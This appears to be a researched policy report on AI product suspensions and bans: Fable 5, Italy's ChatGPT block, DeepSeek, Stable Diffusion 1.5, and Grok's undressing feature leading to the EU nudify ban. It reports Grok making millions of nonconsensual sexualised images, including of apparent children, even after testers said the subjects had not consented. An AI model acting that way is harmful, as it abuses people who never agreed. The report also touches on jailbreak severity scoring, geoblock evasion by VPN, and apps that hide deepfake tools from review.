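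| Discoverability | How easily someone could obtain the technique | It requires specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

The most worrying jailbreak is a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5. It promised to start work on countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one attackers were already using to cripple power grids or banks.

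On Anthropic's evidence, the technique in Amazon's report would score low for capability gain. But a nearly harmless technique can also be simple to use and widely known, so the verdict depends on how the four scores are combined. Anthropic's outline did not specify how to weight them, what score should lead a developer to suspend a model, or who would do the scoring. Amazon and Anthropic had just disagreed about a single report, and a government official who cared more about the model's hidden abilities than about the answers it gave could disagree with both.

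Under the first criterion, the capability gain from a given jailbreak falls as rival models improve, even though an attacker could do as much damage with it as before. There is a good argument for measuring it this way, because withdrawing one model achieves less when others offer the same help. But if every developer used the scale this way, each could point to the others as a reason not to act.

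### What Fable 5's users did without it

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, measured how the suspension affected software developers by following pull requests on GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code that someone must accept, or merge, before it becomes part of the program. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can add a line naming the model that helped, and Hua found 297 developers who had named Fable 5 at least once in its first three days.

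While Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of these developers' Claude pull requests named it. During the suspension, 0.9% named it and 74.6% named Opus 4.8, which is clear evidence that developers switched to another Anthropic model. The data can't show how many people moved to OpenAI or to Chinese open-weight models, because Hua identified models only from Claude's credit line. Only about a third of the developers still active during the suspension opened any pull request with that line.

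The share of all their pull requests that credited Claude did fall, from 16.5% in Fable 5's first three days to 6.7% during the suspension. Some of that work may have gone to rival products. But the share was also 6.7% before Fable 5 came out, so the fall may just reflect the end of a brief enthusiasm for Claude after the launch.

After the model returned, only 26.9% of the group's Claude pull requests named Fable 5. This figure understates the return because another third credited Claude without naming a model, mostly due to one developer's custom settings. Excluding the pull requests that named no model, the share was about 41%. Anthropic had also limited subscribers to using half their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and it released another model, Sonnet 5, on the day the government lifted the controls. Some developers may have decided they didn't need Fable 5, but others were probably saving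 it for difficult work.

Losing Fable 5 seems to have made little difference to how much these developers got done. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5 to allow for changes that affected everyone. With access to Fable 5, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher (95% interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 higher), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only one of the alternative calculations gave a statistically significant gain, of 3.6 points. The Fable 5 group opened an average of 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before the launch and 5.2 after the return.

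These results are seriously limited because more than nine in ten pull requests were merging within a week anyway, which left little room for a better model to help. In a sample that Hua checked, authors had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, usually with no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows that the developer was satisfied with the code, but not how good the code was or how long it took to write. For everyday programming, Opus 4.8 was probably close to an equivalent replacement, even though it scored almost 11 points lower on a standard coding test. We cannot tell from the study whether the same was true for security specialists, who had the most to gain from a Mythos-class model.

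The effects on businesses are much less clear. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) warned that software calling Fable 5 automatically could fail even at companies with only American staff, and that an emergency switch to Opus 4.8 might need a compliance check. Steptoe, another law firm, advised companies not to depend on a single model for anything critical. These warnings are sensible, but they are not evidence that customers had suffered losses. Some personal accounts describe a missed opportunity more than a disruption. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were sorry they never got to try Fable 5.

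The order was also hard to evade because Anthropic shut the model down for everyone. If the company had tried to admit only Americans, foreigners could have lied about their nationality or borrowed an account. The few pull requests that named Fable 5 during the suspension probably contained work done before it.

Fable 5 had been available for just over three days, so the case shows very little about dependence. Few companies could have rebuilt their software around it, and nobody had spent a year talking to it, as some people had with GPT-4o. Most users could go back to whatever they had been using the week before. Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure includes everyone who could have used it, whether or not they had come to rely on it. Taking Opus 4.8 offline instead would almost certainly have caused more disruption.

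The appeals for its return also differed from those for GPT-4o. The most prominent came from security professionals, who argued that the order was taking the best tools away from defenders. They addressed the government, since Anthropic already wanted the model back. The European Commission, which had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, said it was assessing what the order meant for EU citizens. This pressure may have hastened the settlement, but the security professionals had asked the government to drop the controls, and it insisted on changes to the safeguards.

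### The delay to GPT-5.6

The order did not apply to OpenAI, but at the government's request the company delayed the full launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, and gave it first to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. On 3 July, two days after Fable 5 came back, the full launch was still on hold, and OpenAI was discussing it with officials every day. OpenAI released the model more widely later that month.

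The government might have asked for the delay even if it had not acted against Fable 5. The executive order of 2 June had invited developers to give officials access to a new model for up to 30 days before its release. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the preview of GPT-5.6 "government-mandated", while Reuters described it as a request.

After 12 June, however, developers had more reason to agree to such a request. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. A congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

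## National blocks on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's block on ChatGPT in spring 2023 is better evidence than the Fable 5 suspension of how losing a chatbot affects regular users. Italians had used ChatGPT for four months when they lost it for four weeks, almost without warning. People in neighbouring countries kept it, so researchers could compare Italian programmers and financial analysts with similar people elsewhere.

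### Italy's order and OpenAI's return

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, the Italian news agency AGI reported in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later the Garante, the data-protection authority that had acted against Replika in February, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority's president issued the order alone as an urgent measure, and his colleagues ratified it on 8 April, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*.

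The Garante based the order on more than the data breach. It saw no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train the model. It also objected that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, although data-protection law requires personal data to be accurate. Finally, the service was meant for people over 13 but had no age filter, so children could receive unsuitable answers. The Garante (2024) restated these grounds in a later decision.

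As with Replika, complying with an order about data meant closing the service, so OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses on 31 March. It told the Garante that it was willing to cooperate, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory. Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, said publicly that he hoped ChatGPT would return quickly and warned that Italy would fall behind other European countries.

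On 11 April the Garante set out its conditions and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet them (*ChatGPT*, 2023). OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users' ages. It also had to give people a way to correct or erase false statements about themselves. Stronger age checks could follow later in the year. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

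*Theorizing the regulation of generative AI* calls the ban flawed regulation that ignored how the technology works. The demand for corrections supports this criticism, because a language model has no editable file on each person. OpenAI told the Garante that it could not yet correct false statements and offered erasure instead, and the Garante let it return. The criticism applies less to the other conditions, because OpenAI could publish a privacy notice, offer an objection form and ask for a date of birth without changing the model.

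### What happened to Italian programmers

The first study of the block appeared while it was still in force. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed 8,193 programmers on GitHub, 1,786 of them in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison countries from the change in Italy:

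effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (others after − others before)

This removes anything that affected all three countries equally, such as the approach of Easter. It assumes that without the block, activity in Italy would have changed as it did in the other two.

Their preferred measure was whether someone had published a release, a packaged version of a program for others to install. They compared the Monday and Tuesday before the block with the first Monday and Tuesday after it. Among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the other countries, about half the average of 2.4%. They found no significant difference over the next three working days.

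Kreitmeir and Raschky overstated their result when they concluded that Italy's block on ChatGPT had halved Italian developers' output for two days, probably because they were busy finding ways round it. Total activity and two broader measures of output did not fall significantly, and users without a listed organisation showed no clear change on any measure. The estimate is also based on releases, which are so rare that its standard error is compatible with a fall of anything from about 10% to 90%.

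A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. It followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and no longer used releases as the main measure. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. However, Italian users became less likely to close issues, which are reports of bugs or requests for changes. The likelihood fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%, or about a third.

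Surprisingly, less experienced programmers, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, though the effect then shrank. Project owners also accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that beginners had been losing time to wrong answers. They cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. But they could not see who in their sample used ChatGPT, and they acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

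In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for beginners. They counted the projects created, code changes saved and changes proposed by 88,022 users over 16 weeks that included the entire block.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
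| Part of the block covered | First 5 working days | First 4 working days | All four weeks |
| Main result | Releases halved for two days among users with a listed organisation | No significant change in output, but fewer issues closed | Output down 6.4% |
| Newer users | No significant change | More output, and more changes accepted | Output down 15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's short window. That cannot be the whole explanation, because by their own estimates output was already 7.9% lower in the first week. It was 2.9% and 0.7% lower in the next two weeks, differences that could easily be due to chance, and 7.4% lower in the fourth.

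The studies also measured different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a person had done anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each person did in a week. A programmer who saved ten changes instead of fifteen would look less productive only in the second study. But Kreitmeir and Raschky report that their findings were broadly the same when they used counts, so this difference doesn't settle why the studies disagree either. Kreitmeir and Raschky's "less experienced" group was about half their sample and included people with six years on GitHub, whereas Bonabi and colleagues' "novices" were the newest quarter. The block may have hurt true beginners but not people with a few years' experience.

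The block probably had a small effect on the average programmer's public work. It is unclear whether it helped or hurt beginners. Bonabi and colleagues also found that programmers reviewed and discussed other people's code 9.6% more in the four weeks after ChatGPT returned than before the block. They suggest that programmers used the time they saved to help others. But access to ChatGPT alone probably doesn't explain the increase, because the same programmers also had access before the block, when they reviewed less.

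### Hiding a location to keep ChatGPT

OpenAI identified Italian users by their internet addresses. A virtual private network (VPN) gets around this check by sending a user's traffic through a computer in another country, so the website receives a foreign address. Guides to using VPNs for this purpose soon appeared online.

Kreitmeir and Raschky looked for this evasion in daily Google search data for 25 EU countries. They used the other countries to estimate how often Italians would have searched for VPNs without the block. On Monday 3 April, the first working day after the block, searches were 52.2 points above that estimate on a scale where the busiest day scores 100. Over the week, they averaged 20.6 points above it. The scale measures relative search interest, not the share of people who searched.

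Searching for a VPN does not show that someone used one, so Kreitmeir and Raschky also examined Tor, a network that hides a user's address by passing traffic through several volunteers' computers. Websites can recognise and refuse many of these computers, and some users enter the network through unlisted ones, known as bridges. The number of Italians using bridges rose by about 9% during the week, while use of the ordinary entry points hardly changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought users had chosen bridges to avoid being refused by ChatGPT. That is doubtful, because a bridge hides the use of Tor from the user's internet provider, but the website can still identify the computer where the traffic leaves the network. The increase still suggests that more Italians were looking for ways round restrictions.

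The figures are good evidence that some people evaded the block almost at once, but not of how many, because daily data on VPN use were not available. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks, so people may have evaded the block mostly at home.

If many Italians evaded the block and kept using ChatGPT, the effects measured in the studies of programmers understate what a complete block would have done. Bonabi and colleagues tried to address this by looking only at the first week, when they assumed few people had yet adopted a VPN, and found similar effects. But searches for VPNs were highest on the first working day, so many people were probably setting them up that week, which would make it a poor test of what would have happened without them.

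Some programmers didn't need to evade the block, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy. So did the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. An Italian developer also launched PizzaGPT, a website that passed questions to OpenAI's API. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were available, while Bonabi and colleagues claim that Italians had no other general chatbot. Bonabi and colleagues are right about Bard, which did not reach the EU until July 2023, but they overlook Bing's chatbot.

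Bonabi and colleagues tested whether programmers had switched to Copilot. If they had, the block should have reduced output less in projects using programming languages that Copilot supported. Output fell by 5.2% in those projects and by 8.5% in the others. Bonabi and colleagues treat the two figures as similar and conclude that few people switched. The difference is too uncertain to prove that programmers switched, but it is in the direction that switching would produce.

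### Italian analysts and firms

Financial analysts were less free to install software of their choice. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues studied them in a draft, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), and a published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025). They compared analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian company. Company news reached both groups, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the block.

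The draft covered 177 analysts and 112 companies, and used the country codes of the analysts' office telephone numbers to identify those in Italy. During the block, analysts in Italy became 10.9% less likely than those abroad to issue a forecast. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for Italian shares also widened, which usually means investors are less sure what a share is worth. It widened less for companies with many foreign shareholders, who could still use ChatGPT.

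In the draft, Bertomeu and colleagues matched 228 Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in the EU and in Britain. They reported that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to AI, mainly in information and professional services, did about 9% worse during the block. They found no significant reaction in the Italian market as a whole.

A four-week loss of ChatGPT is unlikely to have cut a company's value by 9%, especially as most observers expected the service to return. If lost productivity had caused the fall, share prices should have recovered when the service returned, but two months later they had not. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors still feared stricter privacy rules. That is plausible, but the fall would then reflect investors' reaction to Italian regulation rather than ChatGPT's value to the companies.

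The abstract of the published version omits the 9% result and concentrates on analysts and investors. It adds that Italian analysts used AI less during the block, as measured by software for detecting AI-written text, and that their forecasts became less accurate. The effects were larger for analysts whose earlier reports looked more AI-assisted. Such software makes mistakes, but it should make them about equally for Italian and foreign analysts. The drop in detected AI use is the most direct evidence that the block reduced use of the technology, at least among people working on company networks.

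All of this research concerns the ChatGPT of spring 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 just over two weeks before the block, and programmers generally copied code between a chat window and their own files. Coding tools now edit those files and run programs themselves, so removing one could disrupt far more work. The finding that some programmers did better without ChatGPT may also be out of date, since it probably depended on how often the 2023 version was wrong.

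### DeepSeek's app, website, API and weights

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. People could use DeepSeek's models in a phone app, on a website or through an API, and all three sent what they typed to DeepSeek, which stored it in China. DeepSeek also published R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell the model. A government that wanted to stop people using DeepSeek therefore had to consider the app, the website, the API and the published weights, and the measures taken in 2025 differed in which of these they restricted.

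Italy again acted early. On 28 January the Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it kept them. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante rejected this answer and on 30 January ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

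Formally, this order was much the same as the one OpenAI had received. But OpenAI had accepted the Garante's authority, blocked Italian users itself and negotiated its return within a month. DeepSeek denied that the Garante had any authority over it, so there was little to negotiate. Removing an app from a store stops new downloads but does not delete the app from phones that already have it. The website also remains available unless DeepSeek or an internet provider blocks access.

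South Korea's measure was narrower, and DeepSeek accepted it. The app had more than a million weekly users there when the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, raised concerns. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law and suspended new downloads on 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open, though the regulator advised against entering personal information.

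In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included what people typed into the chatbot, which went to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek said it had stopped sending those messages. It revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April, about ten weeks after the suspension began. The suspension limited the app's growth, but existing users kept access, so they didn't need a VPN and had little reason to protest.

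Other governments restricted DeepSeek only for their own staff. Taiwan told public agencies not to use it, Texas banned it from state devices, and Australia ordered federal bodies to remove it from their systems, all by early February 2025. Several South Korean ministries also blocked it on their computers. These bans are easier to enforce than a national block because the government controls the devices, but they do not stop an official from using DeepSeek on a private phone.

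| Measure | App | Website | DeepSeek's API | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, from January 2025 | Removed from stores; installed copies remained | Within the order, if DeepSeek complied | Within the order where it handled Italian users' data | Private copies unaffected |
| South Korea, February to April 2025 | New downloads suspended; installed copies still worked | Open | Open | Unaffected |
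| Bans on government devices | Closed to staff at work | Closed to staff at work | Usually closed to staff at work | Private copies unaffected |

None of these measures withdrew the weights. Within about a week of R1's release, Clément Delangue, chief executive of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, counted more than 500 modified versions with a combined 2.5 million downloads. Downloads can outnumber users, since one person or automated system can fetch the same files many times, but R1 had clearly spread well beyond DeepSeek's control before most governments acted.

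Few people could run the full R1 at home, because it needs several expensive graphics chips. But people could run smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, or use the full version on another company's computers. Microsoft offered R1 to its cloud customers on 29 January, and AWS did the same on 30 January, the day of Italy's order. A business could therefore use the same model without sending anything to DeepSeek.

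Whether this was a gap in the restrictions depends on their purpose. The Italian and South Korean regulators were worried about personal data reaching DeepSeek and its partners. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer sends no data to DeepSeek, so leaving local use unrestricted was consistent with the regulators' aims. If a government objected to what the model could do, such as helping someone write malicious software, blocking the app would achieve very little, because the same capability would remain available from cloud companies and on private machines, possibly with fewer safeguards.

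### The deletion of Stable Diffusion 1.5

DeepSeek left R1's weights online, but the American AI company Runway took down Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator it had released on Hugging Face in October 2022. In late August 2024, Runway deleted the repository from which people downloaded the model, along with its other repositories on the site. It gave no public explanation at the time.

Runway may have deleted the repository for safety reasons, though nothing shows that it did. Eight months earlier, in December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, had reported suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the collection of web images from which the model's training data came. It recommended that, where feasible, sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures.

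The deletion broke software that downloaded the model from Runway's address each time it ran on a new machine. It did not affect people who already had the files. The model's licence allowed redistribution, and other users soon uploaded mirror copies to Hugging Face. One mirror used the model's name and carried a note that it replaced Runway's deleted page. Many developers only had to change one line of code to point to the new address.

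Hugging Face could have removed the mirrors too, which would have made the model harder for casual users to find. But copies would have remained on other sites, along with thousands of image models that hobbyists had built from version 1.5. Because the deletion removed the original publisher's page as a reference, anyone who downloaded a mirror had to trust its uploader or compare the files with an older copy to check for changes.

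## Grok's image tools and the ban on undressing software

After Runway deleted the download page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, people who already had the model could still use all its functions. In January 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI tried to remove one function from its chatbot, Grok, while keeping the rest of the product running. Grok has an account on Musk's social network, X, where users can publicly give it tasks.

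On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature for altering photographs of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. A user could type a request such as "remove her clothes", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Users did this to photographs of women and children on a very large scale.

### How many images Grok made

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that Grok made and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Their estimate covers nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, arrived at about 3 million over eleven days. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes the method: CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X in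 that period. With the help of an AI system, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, a count that appears in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The total follows by scaling up:

12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

The two estimates are compatible. CCDH covered a longer period and counted men and children as well as women, and heise online's *Analyses* notes that the lower figure is based on a conservative reading of the data.

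CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images appeared to show children. This number is less certain than the 3 million figure because it depends on only about 100 pictures in the sample. Sampling error could make it about 20% too high or too low, compared with around 1% for the 3 million figure. Classification mistakes probably matter more for both, since it is hard to judge from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but CCDH's figure is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and its category was not a legal one.

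CCDH's figure of 3 million is an estimate of sexualized images, not victims. The category included swimwear and underwear, and Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out that CCDH did not assess whether people had consented to the edits. Some of the people shown may have asked for them. But if Grok made only a third of the images without consent, that would still be a million in eleven days.

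### What X restricted and what still worked

X first put the responsibility on its users. In early January its Safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January X limited the image feature to paying users. This reduced the number of people who could use Grok to undress someone and made them easier to identify, but subscribers could still make the same images.

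X made the more important change on 14 January, when it added technical barriers to editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also blocked the feature in places where such images were illegal. Engadget reported that the standalone Grok app still undressed real people after that date, so users could still make the images privately even though X had blocked the most public way to do so.

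In later tests, Reuters journalists told Grok that the people in their photographs had not consented, and it still produced sexualised images of them, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. In April, a developer whose app had turned up in a search for undressing tools said that it used Grok to generate images, and promised to tighten its moderation after learning what Grok could produce, International Business Times UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reports. Other companies' software could apparently still use Grok features that X had restricted on its own site.

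Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, gave a more favourable account in an update of 14 October. It wrote that in January xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, had stopped people from using standalone Grok to generate or view images of real people in revealing attire. The company may have done this after Engadget's report, or the filter may have worked only some of the time. SpaceXAI has since blocked pornographic images for people with British internet addresses and stopped its companion chatbots, including one called Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. People can get around an internet address check with a VPN, as Italians found in 2023.

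### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. By then X had limited the feature to subscribers but had not yet restricted what subscribers could do with it. Malaysia's communications regulator complained that X was relying mainly on users to report abuse. The regulator lifted the block on 23 January, after X confirmed that it had added safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February because X had made written commitments, but reserved the right to block Grok again.

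Both governments blocked Grok's own website and app but not X, where Grok's account reportedly kept replying to users. The blocks therefore did little to stop the public abuse that had prompted them. They may have worked better as a threat, since X made its main change three days after Malaysia acted. But Britain and the EU were also pressuring the company that week, so it is hard to say how much the two blocks contributed.

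### Two investigations without a decision

Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Nine months later, it had gathered its evidence but had not decided whether X broke the law. If it thinks X did, it must first send X a provisional view and let the company respond.

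During the investigation, Ofcom found that accounts without a verified adult user could sometimes see pornography on X, and X fixed this. Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. It had said from the start that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in standalone Grok, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. The restrictions on standalone Grok came from talks with Ofcom, which had no power to order them.

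The European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is conducting a separate inquiry.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual risk reports mentioned Grok, although the chatbot was part of the site. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a system related to it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could avoid assessing a dangerous tool by treating it as a separate product. Vergnolle also warns that the US administration is pressing European regulators to enforce the Act less strictly, and thinks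 a weak outcome here would be a bad sign for cases where the content is less clearly illegal.

### The EU ban of 2 December 2026

The scandal helped to produce a new rule. In May 2026 the EU's institutions agreed to add undressing software to the practices that the AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits. Companies had until 2 December to comply. Infobae's *Unión Europea prohibió las apps de IA que desnudan fotos de personas* (2026) lists what the ban forbids:

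- selling systems in the EU that are designed to make sexual or intimate content of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material
- selling systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making it
- using a system to make it

The ban covers images, video and audio. The second prohibition extends it beyond specialised apps. The law firm Taylor Wessing, quoted in 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026), interprets it as covering ordinary image generators if users can predictably get such content from them without substantial technical changes and the developer has not built in adequate protection. A company could therefore keep selling an image generator after fixing its safeguards, but an app that exists to undress people would have to close.

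Much of what Grok produced may still fall outside the ban. The regulation refers to realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity. Under that wording, it might be lawful to generate a picture of a stranger in a bikini, even if she found it humiliating. The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban the day it took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

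National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office, which also supervises general-purpose models. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. But Kronen Zeitung's *KI-Deepfakes* reports that Austria and two other member states had not yet set up an AI authority. Ireland's authority was five months old.

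*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited undressing websites still opened from Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The unavailable site was subject to Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). To avoid harming anyone, the testers uploaded a realistic picture of a person who did not exist. No site rejected the picture, eight began undressing it without payment, and six returned a nude image for free.

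The sites' main precaution was to ask users to confirm, usually by ticking a box, that they had consent, which is hard to reconcile with a law that requires "explicit consent" from the person shown. A test with an invented face cannot strictly prove that a site would accept a real one, so Mantzarlis proposes that regulators allow testing with photographs that volunteers donate. A check on the first day is also weak evidence of how the ban will work once authorities have had time to investigate.

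### Control through app stores

On 2 December the Commission also sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, this time under the Digital Services Act. It asked whether they had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and how they were preventing people, including minors, from finding and downloading illegal apps. Such a request can lead to an investigation but does not accuse a company of wrongdoing. The Commission had already asked Apple and Google about undressing apps in October 2025, according to Channels TV's *EU Grills Apple, Snapchat, YouTube Over Risks To Children* (2025).

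Six months after those first questions, the apps were still easy to find. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, searched both stores for terms such as "undress" and "deepfake". According to Business Today's *Banned but booming* (2026), it found that 18 of the 46 apps in Apple's results and 20 of the 49 in Google Play's could render women nude or scantily clad. After the report, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. The stores had profited from such apps by taking a share of in-app payments, and had shown advertisements for some of them.

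App stores also have trouble detecting disguised software. In autumn 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics exposed a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as language tutors, workout coaches or pet-photo editors. International Business Times Australia's *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* explains that an app appeared harmless when Apple or Google reviewed it, then loaded a hidden web page for certain users, such as those who had installed it after tapping an advertisement on Facebook or Instagram. Apple removed 19 of these apps when journalists contacted it, and Google had already removed most of those in its store. At one point, though, the operators were registering about 30 new app websites a week.

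Websites do not need an app store. ISD's *Mapping the ’Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that 52.4% of the traffic to the ten largest undressing sites came from people who went directly to the address. Removing a site from search results would not stop them. But the sites rely on other large companies. All ten that Mantzarlis tested used Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. Eight let people log in with a Google account, and at least five took payment through firms such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal. Cutting off those services would be a stronger measure than hiding the sites, at least against operators who want to make money.

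### Where people could go instead

Users still had many alternatives after the restrictions on Grok. ISD, a think tank that studies online harms, found 181 undressing websites that people in Britain could open on 1 April 2026, only two of which checked that visitors were adults. Together the sites had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. ISD had earlier counted 31 sites with 20.7 million visits in May 2025, but the two studies used different methods and traffic measures, so they do not show how fast the business grew.

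Nobody has measured how many people moved from Grok to these sites. They were popular before X restricted anything, and the ISD average covers December 2025 to March 2026, which includes weeks both before and after the restrictions. Figures on victims are also inconclusive. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) reports that analysts at a helpline confirmed more manipulated sexual images of children in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The increase could reflect more abuse, greater awareness of the helpline, or both, and the charity did not trace the images to particular tools.

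Even if every determined user found another site, restricting Grok on X probably prevented some abuse. To use a specialised site, someone has to look for it, upload a photograph and post the result elsewhere. On X, a short request was enough to create the image and post it where the victim's followers could see it. People who acted on impulse, or because everyone else seemed to be doing it, are the least likely to have gone to the trouble of using another site.

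Locally run models are harder to control. At least two of the sites in Mantzarlis's test labelled their model as Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, though the labels may be wrong. The EU ban makes it illegal to digitally undress someone with such a model, even at home. To enforce this, the authorities would generally have to find the pictures first, so they would be acting after the harm the ban is meant to prevent.

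### Why reversal pressure was weaker

OpenAI's worries about GPT-4o were mostly about its users, who could reply that the risk was theirs to take. Grok's image tools harmed the people in the photographs, who usually had not consented. Anyone who wanted the function back would have had to publicly defend, under an account name, making pictures that humiliated identifiable women or were illegal in many countries. Whether harm to third parties justifies giving governments more power is a separate question.

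Most Grok users also lost nothing when the feature was removed. The chatbot kept its personality, its memory of past chats and its other uses, so nobody lost a companion or had to rebuild their working habits. Public opinion favoured restrictions too. The Internet Watch Foundation's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a British poll in which 82% of adults said the government must ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. The charity published the poll alongside its own campaign, and the question was not about Grok, but a majority that large would make restoring the feature an unattractive cause for any politician.

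The later British limits on Grok are more open to challenge. An adult who used Grok for legal pornography or had explicit conversations with Ani was not necessarily harming anyone else. These users have much the same complaint as the Replika subscribers of 2023.

People remained interested in undressing software, although there was no protest like #keep4o. The ten sites that Mantzarlis examined received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026. People who used these sites had no need to petition Musk and had good reason to keep quiet about what they were doing.

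## What happened when other popular products were removed

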